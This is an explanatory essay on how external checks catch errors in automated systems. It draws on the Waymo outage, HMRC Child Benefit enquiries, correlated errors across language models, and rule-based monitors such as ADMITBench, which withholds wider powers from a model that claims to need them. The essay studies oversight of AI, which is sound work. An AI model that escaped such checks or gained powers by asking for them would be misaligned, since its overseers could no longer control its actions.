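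On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's cars normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But some cars also sent requests for confirmation, and so many sent them at once that a backlog formed. Cars waiting for an answer added to the traffic jams, and Waymo suspended its service.

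A hypothetical example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 20 employees each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they handle 40 a minute. On an ordinary day, 10 requests arrive each minute and almost nobody waits. Now suppose 800 cars request help within five minutes, all with good reason. The employees answer 200 in that time and leave 600 waiting. Even if no more requests arrive, the last car blocks a junction for another 15 minutes while it waits for a referral that normally takes 30 seconds.

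Chow's rule treats the cost of a review as fixed. This works when doubtful cases arrive independently, since a team that can handle the average can usually handle a little more, but not when one event raises uncertainty in many systems at once. An organisation needs to know how many cases it might have to refer in its worst hour, as well as how many it refers in a year. It also needs a safe default for cases that have to wait. A car might pull over, and a benefits agency might continue payments.

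The remedy can be cheaper than hiring more reviewers. All the cars were uncertain about the same thing, so telling the whole fleet about the power cut would answer many of the requests at once. Waymo said it would give its cars more information about outages so that they could act more decisively. Flagging a shared cause helps in this way only if someone notices that the requests are alike and can send one answer to all of them.

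The same problem developed more slowly at HMRC. It opened 268 enquiries in the week of 8 September 2025 and 5,240 in the week of 20 October, when it had nearly 22,000 open. Calls from families rose from 132 a week in mid-September to more than 3,200 at the end of October. HMRC was asking each family to resolve a doubt that it could sometimes have resolved from its own payroll records. It completed 76% of the enquiries into eligible families by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, so about 1,000 of these families had to wait until the new year.

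### Why some removals went better than others

The number of people involved doesn't explain these results. Waymo's cars have no driver and crash less than the human benchmark. HMRC had staff at every stage and still wrongly stopped thousands of payments, having removed the main source that could contradict the travel data before a family's payments stopped. MASAI halved the human reading of most scans but kept a radiologist who could look at the image itself.

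The organisations also differed in what they measured. The MASAI researchers counted cancers that appeared after screening, and Waymo's record consists of crashes it must report. Neither measure depends on the system's own estimate of its performance. HMRC tracked the number of ineligible claims it found and the money it saved, but did not directly measure what happened to eligible families. It noticed the problem through telephone calls, but total Child Benefit complaints never rose.

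Expanding in stages limits the damage only if each stage waits for the results of the one before. HMRC started slowly, with about 2,000 enquiries by mid-September, but it began deciding these cases only in October, so it expanded the scheme before it knew any outcomes. If it had waited, and the early cases had been like the later ones, it would have wrongly suspended about 1,200 families instead of 14,400. Settling the first 2,000 cases would have taken several months because the ineligible ones closed slowly, but HMRC could have seen much sooner that too many of the families were eligible.

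How long an organisation can reasonably wait before removing a check or a person depends on whether it can undo its mistakes. HMRC repaid the money it had withheld, but it couldn't undo the weeks parents had gone without it, and by April 2026 it had paid only £3,200 in compensation, to 51 people. The harm from a missed cancer or a serious crash can't be reversed by a repayment. That justifies a large trial before a screening programme drops its second reader, and a long driving record before a company removes the person at the wheel. A benefits agency can reasonably rely on smaller trials, as long as it keeps paying people while it finds out whether it is wrong.

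## Tests of checking outputs against external sources

HMRC's payroll check could clear a family even when the travel match looked convincing, because an employer's wage report doesn't depend on airline records. External checks generally have this advantage over a model's confidence score, which is calculated from the same input as its answer, so neither reflects information missing from that input.

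For example, any score based on the two Australian women's identical tax records would have been the same for both, although only one owed money. Lin and colleagues similarly argue that some of an agent's uncertainty comes from unreliable tools and changing surroundings, and that nobody can estimate that part by examining the model alone.

### Five kinds of external check

An organisation can compare an output with a record, a second measurement, an executable test or proof, a retrieved document, or a later outcome.

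| Kind of check | Example | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Record | An agency looks up a claimant's wage in a payroll database | The database copied the wage from the tax register |
| Second measurement | A car compares its camera with its laser sensor | Fog hides the object from both |
| Executable test or proof | A developer runs a repaired program on inputs with known results | The tests leave out the input that causes the failure |
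| Retrieved document | A lawyer reads the judgment that an answer cites | The judgment is real, but a later court overruled it |
| Later outcome | An agency counts the refusals that claimants overturn on appeal | Many wrongly refused claimants never appeal |

Tests give the clearest results, usually within seconds, and a proof-checking program can confirm every step of a formal argument. But neither can show the starting facts are right. The code for the benefits agency's wage rule could pass every test, and the agency could still refuse Ana because of somebody else's wage. Records and documents usually need more interpretation, partly because people wrote them for other purposes. A later outcome may be the most direct evidence of an error, but it comes only after the decision has taken effect.

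### How search and code affect an agent's confidence

Language-model agents can perform some of these checks themselves by searching for documents or running code. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, tested how each tool affects an agent's confidence in its wrong answers. They compared three set-ups of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct: without tools, with instructions that allowed it to use a tool, and with both those instructions and reinforcement learning, which trained it to use the tool by rewarding successful attempts. The tool was a search engine for two sets of factual questions and a code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes, for three sets of maths problems.

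The researchers then averaged the model's confidence in its wrong answers for each set-up, counting only the questions it got wrong in all three. Otherwise, the more accurate set-ups would have been compared on harder questions.

| Questions | Tool | Accuracy, no tool | Accuracy, trained with tool | Confidence when wrong, no tool | Confidence when wrong, instructed | Confidence when wrong, trained |
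|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | search | 15.5% | 43.1% | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | search | 18.7% | 27.4% | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | code | 12.2% | 18.2% | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | code | 15.7% | 19.8% | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | code | 63.4% | 77.0% | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more accurate but also more confident in its remaining errors. Code made the trained model more accurate and less confident in its errors. The changes between no tool and training were statistically significant in both directions. Even with code, the model was almost 90% confident in its wrong answers, so its confidence would not have been a useful warning.

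Xuan and colleagues attribute the contrast to the feedback each tool gives. Faulty code often crashes or produces an error message, which clearly signals a problem. A search nearly always returns results, whether or not they answer the question, and the passages often share words with it. The agent then counts the search itself as a check. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of feedback because the subject changed along with the tool. The model's confidence in its wrong maths answers also started at about 97%, so it had far more room to fall than to rise. A better test would give the same questions to agents with each tool and use larger models.

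Training can reduce this overconfidence. Xuan and colleagues asked the model to state its confidence *q*, from 0 to 1, and rewarded it according to the result:

right answer: 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²); wrong answer: −β₂q².

The constants β₁ and β₂ set how much confidence affects the reward. A right answer earns at least 1, and a wrong one earns at most 0. On NQ, this reward cut the expected calibration error from 0.528 to 0.303 and raised the AUROC from 0.600 to 0.699, with slightly better accuracy. A simpler reward cut the calibration error to 0.091, but accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%. The simpler reward gave right and wrong answers the same score when confidence was zero, which weakened the incentive to be right.

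### Citations that don't support the answer

A retrieved document works as a check only if someone compares it with the answer. *Hallucination-Free?*, first released in 2024 by Magesh, Surani and colleagues, tested how often legal research tools fail this comparison. The tools, from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, search legal databases before answering. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, less often than GPT-4 did without such a database. The companies have had time to improve their products since, so these rates are now mainly of historical interest.

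Looking up a citation in a court database shows whether the case exists, so invented cases should be the easiest errors to catch. Finding out whether the case supports the answer requires reading it. Suppose 5 of 100 answers cite an invented case and 20 cite a real case that doesn't support them. The lookup catches the 5 but misses the 20, which may look more trustworthy because their citations passed a check.

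### Simple rules that find confident errors

Some checks need only a little knowledge of what is physically possible. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) describes short programs that flag outputs unlikely to be right. One rule flagged vehicles that briefly disappeared from a video, and another flagged three vehicles that overlapped too closely. A rule for self-driving cars flagged objects on which the camera disagreed with LIDAR, a laser sensor that measures distance. None of the rules took more than 60 lines of code.

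The researchers examined 50 flagged cases for each rule and found that the model was wrong in 88% to 100% of them. They also looked at the ten most confident errors that each video rule found. Some were at the 94th percentile of confidence, meaning the model was more confident in them than in about 94% of its detections. A system that sends only low-confidence cases to a person would have missed these errors.

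These figures don't show what share of all errors the rules caught. The first rule flags vehicles that disappear and reappear, so it can't catch one that the model misses in every frame. The video rules are also only partly external, because they compare a model's outputs with one another. The comparison between camera and LIDAR uses a separate second measurement, and 98% of the cases it flagged contained an error. In the Tempe crash, which Kang and colleagues cite as an example of the problem, Uber's software repeatedly changed its label for the same woman. A rule against such changes could have given an early warning.

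They also used their rules to correct training data without human labelling. For example, if a car was missing from one frame, a program filled it in from the frames on either side. Retraining on the corrected video raised the model's detection score from 34.4 to 49.9 out of 100.

Developers now apply similar rules to agents. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) describes several such systems, including AgentSpec, which lets developers define what triggers a rule and what should happen next. ADMITBench checks a language model's recommendations for industrial plants. If a proposed action fails any essential check, for example because it relies on a faulty sensor, a correct diagnosis can't make up for it. The company Refiant developed the framework with Imperial College London. The framework doesn't yet show that such checks would be adequate in a real plant.

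### Programs that fail together

A check is much less useful if it fails on the same cases as the model. Engineers have studied this problem for decades through N-version programming, in which several teams separately write a program to the same specification and the system uses the majority output. If two programs each fail independently on one input in 1,000, both should fail together on one input in a million.

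Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities wrote programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

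Six of the programs never failed, and the others were right more than 99% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if their failures had been independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times.

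Some students made the same mistake without copying from one another. For example, the programs had to detect whether three points lay on a straight line, which can be done by measuring the angle at one of the points. If the points are on a line, that angle is 180° when the point lies between the other two and 0° when it doesn't. More than one student forgot the 180° case. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

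The experiment also shows the limits of testing. All 27 programs passed their 200 tests, yet 21 later failed. A program that fails on one input in 1,000 has an 82% chance of passing 200 random tests.

Knight and Leveson note that their result concerns one fairly small program and doesn't prove that N-version programming is useless. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify assuming that versions fail independently at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

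Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They used 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the initial tests. On a million further inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs failed independently. They trace many of the shared failures to especially difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

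Majority voting still reduced failures, from 387 for the average single program to 131 for the average group of three. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed. But the averages imply that the other 5,452 averaged about 416 failures each, more than the average single program. Choosing programs from different suppliers or in different programming languages would not reliably have avoided these groups, because Ron and colleagues found clusters of shared failures that spanned both suppliers and languages.

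### Whether a second model counts as an external check

A second model's answer meets the definition of an external source because the first model didn't produce it. But it may be a poor check if both models tend to make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions, pairs drawn from 71 models did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On another set, pairs drawn from 349 models did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, but models prone to the same wrong answers still can't correct one another.

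Using a model from a different company removes only a small part of this overlap. Other things being equal, models from the same company shared wrong answers more often than models from different companies, by 2 percentage points on the first set of questions and 7 on the second. More accurate models also had more similar errors, so as models improve, a second model may find a smaller share of the first one's remaining errors.

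Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had given. Kohli then estimated how many independent votes the nine models were worth, using

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where *k* is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

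All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Their unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, whereas unanimous answers from independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. The panel scored 72.0% overall, and its best member scored 71.8%. People often disagree about these sentences too, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority views. Factual questions would be a cleaner test of independence.

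*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) tested replacing one of seven model judges with a vote from a separate verification procedure. The number of effective votes did not change detectably, but the panel became more accurate, by more than ten percentage points where the vote had been 4–3. One vote can change a majority only when the result is that close. If all seven models agree on a wrong answer, replacing one of them with a correct vote still leaves a 6–1 majority for the error. If a benefits agency counted a payslip as one vote alongside six model opinions, the models could outvote the payslip. The agency would do better to pause the decision when the payslip conflicts with the models, until someone has explained the conflict.

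An organisation that does rely on several models can at least choose ones that differ. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how similar 38 models were by compressing their answers to 100 open-ended prompts. If compressing two texts together saves a lot of space, they probably share patterns. The measure is

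distance = (C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)},

where C(x) is the compressed length of text *x*, and *xy* is the two texts joined together. The researchers then removed the part of the distance that came merely from how often each character appeared.

They tested the same models on ten unrelated benchmarks and measured shared wrong answers on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The average was 0.167 for the pairs most similar on the compression measure and 0.086 for the least similar. Similarity in meaning did not predict the overlap, which averaged 0.141 for the pairs most alike in meaning and 0.139 for the least alike. The compression measure could help an organisation choose its models, but even the least similar pairs still shared more wrong answers than chance would produce, and the relationship may not be causal.

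The information a second model can see probably matters more than which company made it. A second model that reads the same tax record as the first may also assign the warehouse wage to Ana, but one that reads her payslips might notice the conflict. In the trial of ratings from three language models, physicians diagnosed more accurately when they saw the ratings. This suggests that second opinions can help even without new records, although the physicians also saw other cues.

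Correlated models also make it harder for a person to escape an error by going elsewhere. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any employer, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had ranked them at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the gap does not measure how many were rejected in error.

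### What a check needs in order to stop an error

To stop an error before it does harm, a check needs an independent source that also covers the case. HMRC's payroll records could not clear self-employed parents, however accurate they were for employees. When a source has no information on someone, the result should be "unknown", because treating a missing record as confirmation, or as proof against the person, replaces the check with an assumption.

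The check must also match the output to the right record. Even an accurate payroll database would not help Ana if the agency searched it by name and birthday and found the other Ana Reis again. Kang and colleagues encountered the same problem in video. One of their rules depended on another program to track each vehicle from frame to frame. All 50 cases they sampled for that rule contained some error, but in 12% of them the vehicle detector was right and the tracking was wrong.

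A check must return its result before the harm occurs. HMRC's late payroll check cleared 5,327 families, but only after they had lost their payments. Where a full check takes too long, a system can use a safe default instead. Knight and Leveson describe railway software in Sweden that used two separately written programs and switched the signals to red when their outputs differed. A red signal delays the train, but nobody has to work out immediately which program is wrong.

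Someone must have the authority to stop the decision, which Australia's home-care assessors reportedly lack. The failure was subtler in Robodebt, where tribunal members cancelled individual debts but the rule behind them stayed in use. *ADMITBench* handles authority explicitly: it treats "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as valid actions and doesn't let a model gain wider powers by claiming to need them.

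A weakness in any one of these conditions can make the check ineffective, even if the others are strong. If each of the five conditions holds for 90% of the errors that met the previous ones, the check stops only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of all errors. Testing only the database's accuracy would miss most of the remaining failures.

### Monitoring outcomes in banks

US banking regulators treat comparing a model's outputs with later outcomes as a standard part of checking it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies in April, replaced guidance from 2011. It calls for this comparison under the name "outcomes analysis", which can include back-testing, in which a bank compares a model's past predictions with the results. The guidance also recommends continued monitoring, because customers, products and markets change after a bank adopts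 a model.

Benchmarking, or comparing one model with others, has a smaller place in the guidance, as a practical way to assess models whose theory is hard to examine. Its value depends on how independent the other models are. The guidance partly addresses this by advising banks to consider the combined risk from models that rely on the same assumptions, data or methods. It also calls for "effective challenge" by experts who are independent enough to criticise a model and influential enough to get it changed.

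The guidance is not binding, and regulators say they won't criticise a bank just for not following it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. It applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI, which it describes as novel and rapidly evolving. It also excludes fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so it would probably not cover a rule like Robodebt's, even though comparing a few hundred of Robodebt's debts with payslips would have revealed the fault.

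Outcome monitoring also misses some errors that more careful analysis can't reveal. A bank learns whether the people it lends to repay, but not whether the people it refuses would have. If its model underestimates how likely some group is to repay and the bank refuses them, its records contain no repaid loans that would expose the mistake. To check for this, the bank could approve a small random sample of applicants whom the model would refuse, but only where a bad loan would not seriously harm the borrower.

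### When the external source is wrong

External checks can also make errors harder to notice. If a source contains the same error as the model's output, the two seem to confirm each other independently, and people may stop checking. The agents that Xuan and colleagues tested became more confident in their wrong answers after searching, so the risk is more than theoretical.

A weak check can be worse than none if people trust it. Suppose clerks at the benefits agency review all 1,000 common-name claims at a cost of 5,000 and catch all 300 errors. The agency then buys a check that it believes catches 90% of errors, which would leave 30 errors among the 730 claims that pass. That rate of about 4% is below the 5% threshold for review, so the agency stops reviewing claims that pass. If the check actually catches only 10% of errors, 270 wrong decisions go out at a cost of 27,000, more than five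 times what the reviews cost.

The damage comes from cancelling the reviews because of an untested check. If the agency had kept its clerks on the common-name claims, the check could have wasted some money but could not have let those errors through. Before using a pass as a reason to review less, an agency should therefore measure how well the check works on the kind of case the agency is worried about.

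Disagreement between sources is more reliable evidence than agreement. If the tax register shows a wage of 2,100 euros for Ana in June and her employer shows none, at least one record is wrong or describes someone else, even if the two sources are closely related. Agreement is informative only to the extent that the sources are independent. Even a poor source can therefore be useful for identifying records to check, provided that a person resolves the conflict instead of the software automatically choosing the newer record.

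The agency can test the check the same way it would test its clerks, by planting common-name claims that it knows the software matched wrongly. A check that catches only 10% of errors would miss about 53 of 59 planted ones.
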